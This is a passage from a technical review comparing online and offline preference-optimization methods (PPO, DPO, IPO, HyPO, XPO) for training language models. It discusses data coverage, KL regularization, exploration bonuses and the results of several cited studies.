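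| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO beat DPO in every comparison, by an average of 0.7 points, which Ivison and colleagues report is statistically significant. This advantage is small compared with the differences between datasets. Switching from Nectar to UltraFeedback while keeping DPO gained 2.6 points, more than twice what PPO gained over DPO on any dataset.

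The average combines larger differences between PPO and DPO in individual categories. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The coding gain appears on all five datasets. The safety gain comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4; on the other four datasets the two algorithms were within a point of each other. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematical problems, which may account for the better reasoning scores.

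On AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark judged by a language model, PPO led by 3.4 points on average, although overall instruction following barely differed. A study that used only this benchmark would have reported a much larger online advantage. This may help explain why the gap looks wider in Swamy and colleagues' results, which also depend on a language model's preferences. The two studies also differ in tasks, models and scale, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

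Better reward models did little to improve PPO's average score. With UltraFeedback, replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the gain was in grade-school mathematics, where accuracy on the GSM8k benchmark rose from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on a broader mixture of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6. The larger model and the broader data also added information that DPO did not have, so these runs are weak evidence of how much online training can learn from the same comparisons.

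Changing the prompts had a narrower effect. Unlabelled prompts similar to the test questions improved mathematics performance but did little or nothing for overall performance.

### How much depends on tuning?

PPO has many settings, and a poor implementation can hide its advantage. Xu and colleagues asked why models trained with DPO often led academic benchmarks when the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. They attribute much of the discrepancy to how researchers ran PPO, and identify three implementation details that made a large difference.

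- **Advantage normalization** puts the advantages in a batch on a common scale, so that the strength of an update depends less on the scale of the rewards.
- **Large batches** average over more sampled responses, which makes each update less noisy.
- **A moving reference policy** replaces the frozen copy of the SFT model. After each update, the reference shifts slightly towards the current policy, as an exponential moving average of past versions.

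Updating the reference policy during training changes the objective as well as the optimization, because the KL penalty then mainly limits how fast the policy changes rather than how far it can move in total. The equivalence of DPO and RLHF assumes a fixed reference policy, so it doesn't apply to this version of PPO. Some of PPO's improvement could come from the looser constraint.

With these details in place, Xu and colleagues report that PPO beat DPO in every experiment, from dialogue to code generation. Their most prominent result is on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. A PPO-trained model with 34 billion parameters solved 22.4% of the problems when allowed to generate 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters, solved 16.4%. This result shows that PPO can produce a strong programming model, but it doesn't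 compare PPO with DPO, and the two systems differ in more than their final training stage.

Ivison and colleagues also point out that Xu and colleagues' comparison uses ground-truth rewards. In programming, running a new program against tests shows whether it works, which is new information that imputed labels don't provide. PPO's success with such rewards is easier to explain, and it is less relevant to why online training wins when both methods have only the same human judgments.

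Unequal tuning is a less likely explanation for the results with a shared loss, because researchers in two studies put extra effort into tuning the offline method and it still performed worse. Tang and colleagues ran offline IPO with three learning rates, three strengths of regularization and two training lengths, and pooled all the results. They used a single configuration for the online method, though it came from extensive earlier tuning on summarization. Swamy and colleagues used the same settings for both methods and spent much of their effort tuning offline DPO, which scored significantly higher than in earlier work.

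Even so, offline training is awkward to tune. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that theory doesn't guarantee how a lower DPO loss affects the expected reward. A developer therefore can't choose the best checkpoint from the loss alone and has to generate responses and evaluate them. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, for example, quality eventually falls while training continues to optimize the same loss.

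### What the extra computation buys

In Swamy and colleagues' set-up, the online route uses more computation for the same number of policy updates, because it also has to train a reward model, generate 25 summaries per prompt and score them all. For 93,000 training examples, that is as many as 2.3 million summaries. PPO also has to train a value function. None of the four studies compares the routes at equal total computation, and Tang and colleagues explicitly leave computation out of their budget.

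Training offline for longer doesn't seem to close the gap. For Swamy and colleagues' smaller model, a second epoch of offline DPO added 2.5 points, while a round of online DPO from the same starting point added 9.6. Tang and colleagues extended some offline runs to 20,000 steps, five times as long as the standard online run, but these did not reach the online run's peak performance.

A larger offline model is a stronger alternative to online training. The results at 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters suggest that doubling the model's size can improve quality about as much as training online. Online training adds a one-time cost, while a larger model costs more to run for every answer, so the cheaper choice depends on how much the developer will use the model.

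### Does the gap persist in newer models?

The four studies used models that are small or old by 2026 standards. Pythia and Llama 2 both date from 2023, Tang and colleagues' policies had at most 11 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues' had at most 34 billion.

Another comparison comes from speech synthesis, where *Align2Speak* (2025) applies group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to a 380-million-parameter model that others had already trained with DPO. GRPO is related to PPO but has no value function. Instead, it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline for each one (*Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, 2025).

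*Align2Speak* reports results with and without classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the influence of the input text when the model generates speech:

| Measure | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Character error rate, no guidance (lower is better) | 0.89 ± 0.15 | 0.56 ± 0.24 |
| Speaker similarity, no guidance | 0.667 ± 0.003 | 0.759 ± 0.002 |
| Character error rate, with guidance (lower is better) | 0.55 ± 0.10 | 0.53 ± 0.16 |
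| Speaker similarity, with guidance | 0.729 ± 0.003 | 0.783 ± 0.005 |

The voices are clearly closer to the target speaker's after GRPO. Error rates are also lower, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and with guidance the rates are almost identical. Estimated naturalness hardly differs. The two methods use the same prompts but differ in both the loss and the source of the responses. The online training also uses automatic speech recognition, so its feedback isn't limited to a reward model learned from human comparisons. The result extends the online advantage to another kind of model, but it doesn't measure the gap for a newer text model.

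*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online learning may often give better results, but still argues for developing offline methods that go beyond the original DPO. Swamy and colleagues support online training by citing reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, whose developers used on-policy reinforcement learning. Those models are weak evidence about preference data, because their rewards can come from a program that checks answers. Online training may well keep its lead in current models, but neither the six points on Reddit summaries nor the 0.7 points on Tülu 2 is a reliable estimate of its size.

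## Does offline training fail because its data do not cover what the model writes?

Offline losses constrain the policy only on the responses in the dataset. Training can therefore move probability to responses that no labeler has judged, and the loss is the same whether those responses are good or bad. On this account, online training does better because it samples responses from the current policy and evaluates them. A proof supports this explanation, but experiments suggest that it accounts for only part of the online advantage.

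### How probability can drift

In the door example, comparisons of only red and green don't determine blue's probability. If labelers pick green 2/3 of the time, a policy with probabilities (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) for red, green and blue fits the comparisons perfectly, but so does (0.01, 0.02, 0.97). With the original rewards, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the first policy scores 0.693 on the full objective and the second only 0.135. If blue were a bad answer, the second policy would score much lower, but its DPO loss would be the same.

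The comparisons don't determine blue's score on the online route either, but developers usually keep reward scores within a fixed range. If scores run from 0 to 2, the optimal policy writes blue at most 71% of the time, which happens when red scores 0, green 0.69 and blue 2. Blue would need a score of at least 4.57 to reach 97%.

The KL penalty protects more strongly against responses that the reference policy rarely writes. Suppose the reference policy writes blue once in a million times, and red and green equally often. With the same range of scores, the online policy writes blue at most about five times in a million. DPO still permits a policy that writes blue 97% of the time, because its loss contains the reference probabilities of only red and green. But the KL penalty's protection depends on β. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the same reward model could raise blue from one in a million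 to 49%.

Xu and colleagues constructed a similar toy case, which assumes deterministic preferences. If labelers always prefer green to red, any policy that sometimes writes green and never writes red minimizes the DPO loss, even if it nearly always writes blue. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes the case as one in which DPO can choose a response to which the RLHF policy gives zero probability. Xu and colleagues conclude that the policies RLHF can produce are a subset of those DPO can produce. Song and colleagues object that deterministic preferences imply unbounded rewards, and that the case also lets DPO's implicit reward be arbitrarily wrong.

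A loss can permit drift without causing it. A simple policy might store a separate score for red, green and blue and convert the scores into probabilities. Each DPO step on a red–green pair changes those two scores by equal and opposite amounts and leaves blue's score alone. If the colours start out equally likely, training ends with probabilities near 0.23 for red, 0.45 for green and 0.32 for blue, so blue becomes slightly less likely. In a language model, however, all responses share the same parameters, so a step on two responses also changes the scores of the others.

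In practice, training does move the model somewhat away from its dataset. Tang and colleagues found that the winning responses in the dataset became less likely during training in all their experiments, and that the drop was sharpest in the offline ones. Offline training often reduced its loss by making both the winning and losing responses less likely, the losing ones more so. The lost probability must have gone to responses outside the dataset.

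That isn't always harmful, since the best response may be one that nobody compared. Song and colleagues illustrate this with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 numbers that determine its reward. They trained on comparisons among 50 of them and left the best response out. Both DPO and an online method correctly raised its probability, because the comparisons contained enough information about how the 16 numbers determine reward. In a second test, 500 responses had unrelated rewards and the comparisons covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although it had learned nothing about them. Plain gradient descent on a separate score for each response wouldn't do this, as the door example shows, so the second result probably depends on how they set up the policy.

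### Global and partial coverage

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs better data than RLHF does. They assume that the reference policy generated the compared responses, and they define two conditions:

```
global coverage:    π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo   for every policy π
partial coverage:   π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_κ     for every policy π with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ κ
```

Both inequalities must hold for every prompt and response. Global coverage includes a policy that always writes the response least likely under the reference policy, so C_glo is at least one divided by that response's probability. There are about 10^249 possible summaries of 53 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most about 10^-249, and C_glo is at least about 10^249. Partial coverage considers only policies within a KL divergence of κ from the reference policy, so its constant is never larger than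 C_glo and can be much smaller.

Suppose now that the learned reward is accurate on the data, meaning that its mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is at most ε. For DPO, the learned reward is the implicit one. Their results are:

- Without global coverage, some policy that meets DPO's accuracy condition scores minus infinity on the objective.
- With global coverage, a DPO policy falls short of the optimum by at most a multiple of C_glo·√ε.
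- With partial coverage and reward scores between −B and B, an RLHF policy falls short by at most a multiple of C_κ·√ε, where κ = 2B/β.

The proof of DPO's failure uses three responses, and the reference policy gives the third zero probability. Suppose the implicit rewards of the other two are both too low by √ε. If √ε is 0.05 and β is 0.1, each gets exp(−0.5), or 61%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 39% must go to the third response, which makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite.

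The proof for RLHF has three steps. First, because scores are bounded, the optimal policy's average score can exceed the reference policy's by at most 2B, so its KL divergence is at most 2B/β. Second, the RLHF policy is the best one for the learned reward, so it can fall short under the true reward only because of errors in the learned reward on responses that it or the truly optimal policy writes. Third, partial coverage limits how much more often these two policies write any response than the reference policy does. The coverage constant therefore limits how much an error that is small on the reference policy's responses can grow on theirs.

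This argument depends largely on rewards being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model gave the third response an unlimited score. They consider this unrealistic because developers clip or normalize rewards during reinforcement learning. DPO has no such limit on its implicit rewards. The result therefore doesn't contradict the equivalence theorems, which assume that both methods can express the same rewards.

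The two methods also differ less in practice than in the theorem. A language model gives every response some probability, so the infinite loss becomes a large finite one. The guarantee for RLHF assumes exact optimization and can also be weak. With scores between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of 20, which could make some responses far more likely than under the reference policy.

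### Adding a KL penalty to DPO

The theory suggests a simple repair to DPO, using samples from the current policy to control the KL divergence from the reference policy. Song and colleagues call this hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of comparisons from the fixed dataset. It also samples new responses and estimates the divergence by comparing their probabilities under the current and reference policies. The update combines the DPO gradient with one that reduces this divergence. HyPO needs no labels for the new responses and no reward model.

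They tested HyPO on the Reddit summaries with Pythia models. GPT-4 compared summaries for 600 posts, and each figure below is the mean of three training runs with its standard deviation:

| Model size | Method | Win rate (%) | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2 ± 2.5 | 44.9 ± 1.3 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4 ± 2.4 | 27.1 ± 2.3 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4 ± 0.4 | 69.0 ± 3.1 |
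| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5 ± 1.9 | 49.0 ± 4.2 |

New responses thus improved the win rate by 4.3 and 6.1 points without human or imputed labels. The KL divergence fell by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger. When the larger model trained for five epochs, HyPO also stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did.

HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO. Song and colleagues infer that their theory may not explain the whole benefit of online training and suggest that reward models may generalize better. Part of HyPO's gain may also come from a weak DPO baseline. Swamy and colleagues later tuned offline DPO carefully on the same dataset and scored significantly higher than earlier studies had.

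In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the starting model. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. But HyPO also had a length penalty that DPO lacked, so the KL term may not explain all of the difference. Training took 18 hours with HyPO and three with DPO.

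### A steeper penalty without new samples

One purely offline remedy is a penalty that grows faster when a response becomes much more likely than under the reference policy. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. A response that the policy writes 1,000 times as often as the reference policy contributes 6.9 to the first average and 1,000 to the second. Chi-squared preference optimization, a 2024 method by Huang and colleagues, uses a chi-squared penalty. Swamy and colleagues class it as a form of offline pessimism, meaning that it treats poorly supported responses as worse than they appear.

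Repeating the DPO derivation with both penalties adds the ratio itself to each log-ratio in the loss. This limits how far a few wins by chance for a rare response can move the policy. It doesn't help if the response never occurs in the data. In the door example, the new loss still compares only red and green, and the policy (0.0102, 0.0198, 0.97) fits it almost perfectly.

### Training offline on an online run's data

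Tang and colleagues tested a broader version of the coverage explanation, in which online training wins because its responses are more diverse than those in a fixed dataset. They saved all the response pairs from an online run, about 128,000, with the labels from the proxy preference model. Training offline on these pairs in their original order should produce the same updates as the online run, and in their check it did, apart from small numerical differences.

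They then shuffled the pairs and trained offline on them with several learning rates and regularization strengths. The responses and labels were the same as in the online run, and only the order differed. With the IPO loss, this improved little on ordinary offline training, except probably on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to online performance.

The order of the data doesn't have to be exact. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the data to different degrees, performance fell only once the shuffling was substantial. Responses from a slightly older version of the model therefore seem to be good enough, which fits with the success of methods that sample once per round.

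This experiment is strong evidence that diverse responses alone don't produce the online advantage with IPO. It is weaker evidence against drift, because the saved data cover only what the online policy wrote. Shuffling the data changes how the offline policy develops, so it may write responses that the saved data don't contain and the loss can't correct.

Offline training could also fail because the responses in the original dataset are poor. To test this, Tang and colleagues generated new pairs with the final online policy, which wrote much better responses, and labeled them with the golden preference model. After 20,000 steps of offline training on these pairs, the policy was only slightly better than the SFT policy, and its win rate was still low. In theory, the trained policy should be better than the one that generated the data, provided that the generating policy could have written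 any response. Tang and colleagues conjecture that this prediction failed because the strong policy's responses covered too little. The pairs showed which of two good responses was better, but gave no information about the weaker responses that the SFT policy tended to write.

Two more datasets help to separate quality, contrast and closeness to the starting policy. The golden model labelled all the pairs:

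| Source of the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, which resembles the SFT policy's own output | hard to beat |
| SFT policy and online policy after 800 steps | similar to the original; which is better varies by dataset |
| Online policy after 800 and 4,000 steps | worse than with one response from the SFT policy |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, both responses | small gain over the SFT policy |

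The most useful property of the data was that at least one of the two responses came from the starting policy. Higher quality or a larger difference between the responses was not enough. Tang and colleagues explain that including a response from the starting policy lets offline training make a solid first improvement, much like the start of an online run. This supports a narrower version of the coverage account, in which the data must include what the policy writes when it learns from them.

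### Where coverage explains more

With the Best-of-2 loss, which trains the policy to imitate the winning response, offline training on the shuffled data roughly matched online training. A likely reason is that imitation allows less drift. If labelers compare only red and green in the door example and pick green 2/3 of the time, the best policy under this loss gives red 1/3, green 2/3, and blue 0, because any probability given to blue raises the loss. The responses in the data therefore largely determine what the policy learns to write, and their order matters less.

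The order of the training data also mattered less for larger policies. As Tang and colleagues increased the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, training on shuffled data came much closer to online performance on two of three tasks. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. Coverage may account for more of the gap in larger models, but the experiment can't establish a trend because it used only three sizes and unequal training budgets. Developers also can't use the shuffled data to avoid online training, because producing them requires a complete online run.

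Swamy and colleagues found similar evidence in an experiment that replaced the human comparisons with pairs sampled only from the SFT policy and labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO starting from the SFT model then roughly matched offline DPO instead of beating it. Both methods now trained on the SFT policy's own responses, and only online DPO used imputed labels.

Running a round of online DPO on the offline DPO policy still improved its win rate. Swamy and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that reward models do better because they make better use of broad data. The coverage explanation also predicts this improvement, because offline DPO had already moved the policy away from the SFT policy and its responses.

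### Is weak regularization the cause?

Swamy and colleagues accept that offline methods control the distance from the reference policy less well and that this contributes to the gap, but they give four reasons why it can't explain all of it.

Their best reason is that HyPO adds a KL penalty to DPO and still doesn't close the gap with reinforcement learning. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain, because HyPO reduced the divergence without eliminating it, and a stronger penalty might have given different results.

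They also point to SimPO, an offline method that does well on several benchmarks without any explicit penalty for leaving the reference policy. Offline training can therefore succeed without such a penalty, but SimPO's results don't show that it matches an online method trained on the same comparisons, so they are weak evidence about the gap.

Online methods still outperform offline ones in some tasks where staying close to the reference policy isn't particularly useful. Swamy and colleagues cite Choudhury and Sodhi's work on agents that learn from privileged AI feedback as an example. That feedback can add new information, which could explain the online advantage without any difference in regularization.

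Swamy and colleagues used the same regularizer for online and offline DPO and still found a performance gap. But the regularizer constrains the two methods differently, because offline DPO applies it to responses in a fixed dataset, while online DPO applies it to responses the policy has just written. Song and colleagues blame this difference for the offline method's failure.

The reference policy also changes when online DPO starts from the offline DPO policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that updating the reference to the latest policy each round compounds the effect of the reward. Two exact rounds with the same reward move the policy as far as one round with half the β. The comparison that starts from the SFT model doesn't have this problem, and online DPO does better there too.

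The comparison at equal KL divergence by Tang and colleagues is a better test. Offline policies still did worse there, so moving too far can't be the only reason for the gap. Offline training must therefore also move the policy in a worse direction. A failure to limit the total distance can't explain that, but poor coverage could, for instance by letting the policy shift towards responses that nobody has compared.

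### Coverage that improves during training

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the reference policy, while Kim and colleagues follow how it changes during online DPO. The first batch comes from the reference policy and must be large enough to make up for that policy's poor coverage. If the batch is large enough, the update brings the policy closer to the optimal one. The next batch then contains more of the responses that matter, so the policy learns more from the same number of comparisons.

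They compare how many labelled pairs each route needs for the policy's parameters to come within a distance δ of the optimal ones. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the requirements are:

```
offline:   C / δ²
online:    the larger of  R² / δ²  and  C · log(R / δ)
```

C measures how badly policies in the region around the optimum can cover it, and R bounds how far away the optimal parameters may be. With C at 1,000, R at 5 and δ at 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 pairs offline and about 3,900 online. The offline figure is a worst-case lower bound for any method restricted to pairs from the reference policy. The proof assumes a simple class of policies that adjust the reference policy through a fixed set of features, so the numbers don't transfer to real language models. Kim and colleagues also report that, in their experiments on practical alignment tasks, online DPO beat offline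 DPO and improved steadily from round to round.

Poor coverage also hinders online training at the start, because online and offline training both need roughly C pairs before they learn much. A policy that never writes good responses won't get feedback on them. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes the more general point that online preference optimization mostly reshapes what the policy already does and depends on what it writes.

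Better-chosen data can replace part of this sampling. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution of prompts and responses, designed before training to be as informative as possible. In their simplified setting, this removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) instead adds an optimistic term to the online objective to encourage the policy to produce responses outside the existing data.

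The theory of improving coverage assumes that the true judge labels every new pair. In most of the experiments that compare reinforcement learning with offline fine-tuning on the same human data, a learned reward model supplies the labels instead. Kim and colleagues note that the policy then converges to the preferences of whichever judge labels the pairs, so better coverage would help it learn the reward model's preferences faster, including the mistaken ones.

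## What do fresh samples add beyond the preference data?

Fresh responses add new evidence about preferences only if a true judge labels them, but imputed labels may still make the old comparisons easier to learn from. Tang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues imputed every label on fresh responses in their main experiments, so new evidence can't explain the advantage they measured for online over offline training with the same loss. New evidence does matter for developers who can keep collecting a true judge's labels while they train.

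### New labels and exploration

Developers who can collect new preference labels can alternate between collecting them and refitting the policy. Each label carries at most one bit of information, and much less if the learner could already predict it. How much developers learn from each label therefore depends on what the policy writes. Deliberately trying actions to learn about them is called exploration.

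Most iterative methods sample from the current policy and rely on its randomness to produce new responses. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration and includes in this category online DPO and a KL-constrained iterative method by Xiong and colleagues. The guarantees for the latter method require a reference policy that already covers good responses.

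Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy may favour a response that the reference policy almost never writes. If one response has a reward 1 higher than all the others, its odds under the optimal policy are exp(1/β) times its odds under the reference policy, or about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. The optimal policy would write this response half the time even if the reference policy wrote it only once in 22,000 attempts. Someone sampling pairs from the reference policy would need about 11,000 pairs for this one prompt to see it once. A weaker penalty lets the optimal policy favour even rarer responses, but these are harder to find by sampling from the reference policy. At β = 0.05, the response could be as rare as one in 485 million, and finding it would take about 243 million pairs.

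Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail in this way, using an example with one prompt and two possible responses in which the true judge labels every pair. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy for which online DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best achievable objective for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. This is 259 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. Offline DPO fails in the same example, so both methods share this weakness. The result doesn't cover the common setting of β = 0.1.

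### The XPO bonus

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), the method that Xie and colleagues propose, changes online DPO in two ways. In each round it samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, instead of both from the current policy. After the judge has compared them, XPO refits the policy to all the comparisons so far by minimizing

```
DPO loss  +  α · Σ log π(ỹ|x)
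```

The sum runs over responses ỹ sampled from the reference policy, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Minimizing the sum lowers the policy's probability of producing these responses, which leaves more probability for others.

Xie and colleagues interpret the bonus as optimism, which in reinforcement learning means acting on the most favourable view of the world that the data allow. In the formula for the optimal policy, a familiar response has a low probability when Z(x) is large, and Z(x) is large when some other response has a very high reward. Giving familiar responses little probability therefore amounts to assuming that better ones exist. The next round tests this assumption, and either the policy produces a good response or the judge's verdict corrects the mistake.

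In the door example, comparisons of only red and green don't determine blue's probability, and the bonus favours a policy that writes blue 97% of the time. Offline training would never check that choice. With fresh samples, the policy will almost certainly write blue in the next round, and a true judge will evaluate it.

To come within ε of the best objective, XPO needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to

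```
C_cov · log|Π| / ε²

where C_cov = min over μ of the largest ratio π(y|x) / μ(y|x)
```

Here |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent. The coverability, C_cov, is the largest ratio over all those policies and all responses, with the sampling distribution μ chosen to make that ratio as small as possible. It measures how well the best possible data could cover the policies, while guarantees for passive methods depend on how well the reference policy covers them. In the example with two responses, a uniform μ keeps C_cov at 2 or less, no matter how rarely the reference policy writes the better response.

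The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy and that training finds the exact minimum. The bonus makes that minimum harder to find, and Xie and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow as β shrinks. The number of rounds also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and they regard this growth as inherent to the Bradley-Terry model. C_cov can in principle be as large as the number of possible responses, so the guarantee is useful only if the available policies have a lot in common.

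In a first experiment, Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with and without the bonus. A preference model supplied the labels. Arena-Hard is another chat benchmark:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8k (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
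| XPO, round 1 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.57 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |

After three rounds, the model trained with the bonus scores about two points higher on each chat benchmark and three points higher in mathematics than the model trained without it. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change chat win rates by three to four points, so the experiment doesn't establish that the bonus works. On the chat benchmarks, the improvement from round 1 to round 3 is larger than the difference between the two models, with or without the bonus. But each round also added new prompts and labels, so part of that improvement may come from having more data.

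They also evaluated a model trained with cruder exploration, whose developers sampled eight responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst. It used four times as many responses as XPO and scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, at 31.7, but only 23.1 on Arena-Hard.

### Can greedy methods do without a bonus?

A greedy method maximizes the current estimate of the reward under the KL penalty, with no exploration bonus, and samples from the resulting policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that even without the bonus, the total shortfall from the optimal policy over T rounds grows no faster than log T, so going from a thousand rounds to a million about doubles the bound.

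*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* goes further by using an easier measure of success, which is whether the learned reward ranks the best response first, regardless of the probabilities the policy assigns. By this measure, the total loss of a greedy online method stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. The proof relies on the KL penalty and bounded rewards, which keep each response's probability within a fixed factor of its reference probability, so the policy keeps sampling alternatives. The proof also assumes that the best response beats every other response by some minimum margin. This is a strong assumption for text, where moving a comma produces a new response of nearly the same quality.

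These results don't contradict Xie and colleagues' example, because a method can satisfy their bounds and still take an impractically long time to find a rare response. The bounds in *Greedy Sampling* contain factors of exp(1/β), which is the same 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. In *Demystifying*, with pairs of responses, rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the bound on the total loss contains a factor of exp(80), or more than 10^34. These are worst-case bounds, and real training may do far better.

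*Demystifying* also proves that a fixed set of comparisons sampled from the reference policy is enough to identify the best response, with an expected loss that falls exponentially as the set grows. This offline bound doesn't contain the factor of exp(80). The theory therefore helps explain why simple methods work, but gives no reason to prefer online ones.

Its simulations test favourable cases. Each prompt has six possible responses, each starting with a probability of 1/6 under the reference policy, so the method has no rare response to discover. The online runs also use values of β between 1/3 and 1. The loss is close to zero well before round 100.

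Passive sampling should therefore work well when the starting model already writes good responses fairly often. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) treats this dependence as a question of computation as well as data. For example, if a model writes a good summary once in ten attempts, 25 samples include at least one good summary 93% of the time. If it does so once in a thousand attempts, the figure is 2.5%. A good starting model therefore needs far fewer samples to produce a good summary, whether a person or a reward model then picks it out.

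### How imputed labels could help

The data-processing inequality implies that imputed labels add no information, but it doesn't rule out that they help a learner with limited computing power use the information it already has. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a Sudoku puzzle. The printed numbers already determine the solution, so filling in another square adds no information, but it makes the puzzle easier to finish. They also cite research on computational-statistical gaps, which has found problems where redundant data reduce the computation needed for a solution.

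In preference training, the reward model and the reference policy already determine the optimal policy. Sampling summaries and ranking them with the reward model makes part of that policy explicit, which gives gradient descent a direct signal about what to change.

Tang and colleagues' experiment supports this account. With the IPO loss, the same responses and labels helped much less when the model trained on them in random order.

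### Where fresh samples help most

If fresh samples mainly help a policy reach responses it rarely produces, they should matter less when it already produces the best responses often. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a toy problem and then with language models.

Tajwar and colleagues studied a toy problem in which each response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the learner can calculate the true reward exactly. One reward function peaks on tokens that the reference policy rarely writes, and the other peaks near its most common tokens. They kept the total number of samples fixed and varied how many the policy generated before each round of updates. With large batches, the later updates use responses from an outdated policy. Smaller, fresher batches gave faster learning and higher rewards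 with both functions, but stale samples did much less harm when the reward peaked near the common tokens. Errors in a reward model can't explain these results, because the learner uses the true reward.

They then trained language models with PPO against a reward model learned from comparisons. The true reward depended only on the length of the response:

| Setting | Best length | Preference data | Effect of fresher samples |
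|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | as short as possible, rare under the reference policy | similar to the reference policy's responses | faster learning and a higher true reward |
| Mode Length | 203, the dataset's average, common under the reference policy | similar to the reference policy's responses | little or none |
| Skew Length | as short as possible, rare under the reference policy | 95% artificially shortened | faster learning and a higher true reward, with larger gaps in the learned reward than in Min Length |

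In Min Length, for example, PPO raised the learned reward faster with batches of 64 or 128 responses than with 192 or 256.

Swamy and colleagues summarize the finding as an advantage for online methods when the highest-reward responses fall outside the preference data. Skew Length doesn't fit this summary, because its data include plenty of short responses, which earn high reward. In both settings with a clear benefit, the reference policy rarely writes the best responses. Training therefore has to change the policy a lot, and fresh samples help even when the preference data already include those responses.

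Most of these runs compare fresher with staler online training. Tajwar and colleagues also compared offline DPO with online DPO whose labels came from the learned reward model. The online version learned faster and ended with a better policy in Min Length and Skew Length, but all the methods performed about equally well in Mode Length. This is direct evidence that labels from a learned reward model can help, at least when the reward is as simple as length.

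Real preferences probably resemble Min Length more than Mode Length, except that labelers often favour responses much longer than the typical one, rather than shorter. The reward therefore peaks away from what the reference policy usually writes. Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for instruction following, with a gold reward model in place of human labelers. Staler samples lowered the gold reward in this experiment too.

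Training can reuse a sample for several updates. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to PPO's limit on updates from responses that no longer match the current policy. Imitating the best of several samples, which has no such limit, worked better with two updates per sample than with one, but many more updates made the policy worse.

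The loss also matters. Offline DPO beat imitating the preferred responses in Min Length and Skew Length, and adding fresh samples improved DPO further. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the two benefits complement each other, because fresh samples cover more of the possible responses and the model learns more from each batch with a contrastive loss.

Offline DPO can make preferred responses either more or less likely. On AlpacaFarm, it made both preferred and rejected responses less likely, as Tang and colleagues often saw with IPO. But with a larger model, Mistral 7B, and the more varied responses in UltraFeedback, it made preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely.

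### A test with three times as many prompts

Xu and colleagues argue that offline training must escape additional local minima, solutions that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Swamy and colleagues object that their own online and offline runs minimize the same loss with the same number of samples, so it is unclear why one should be easier. They take the Sudoku version of the argument more seriously and test it. They reason that if redundant samples make a good policy easier to find, adding more of them should improve the policy further.

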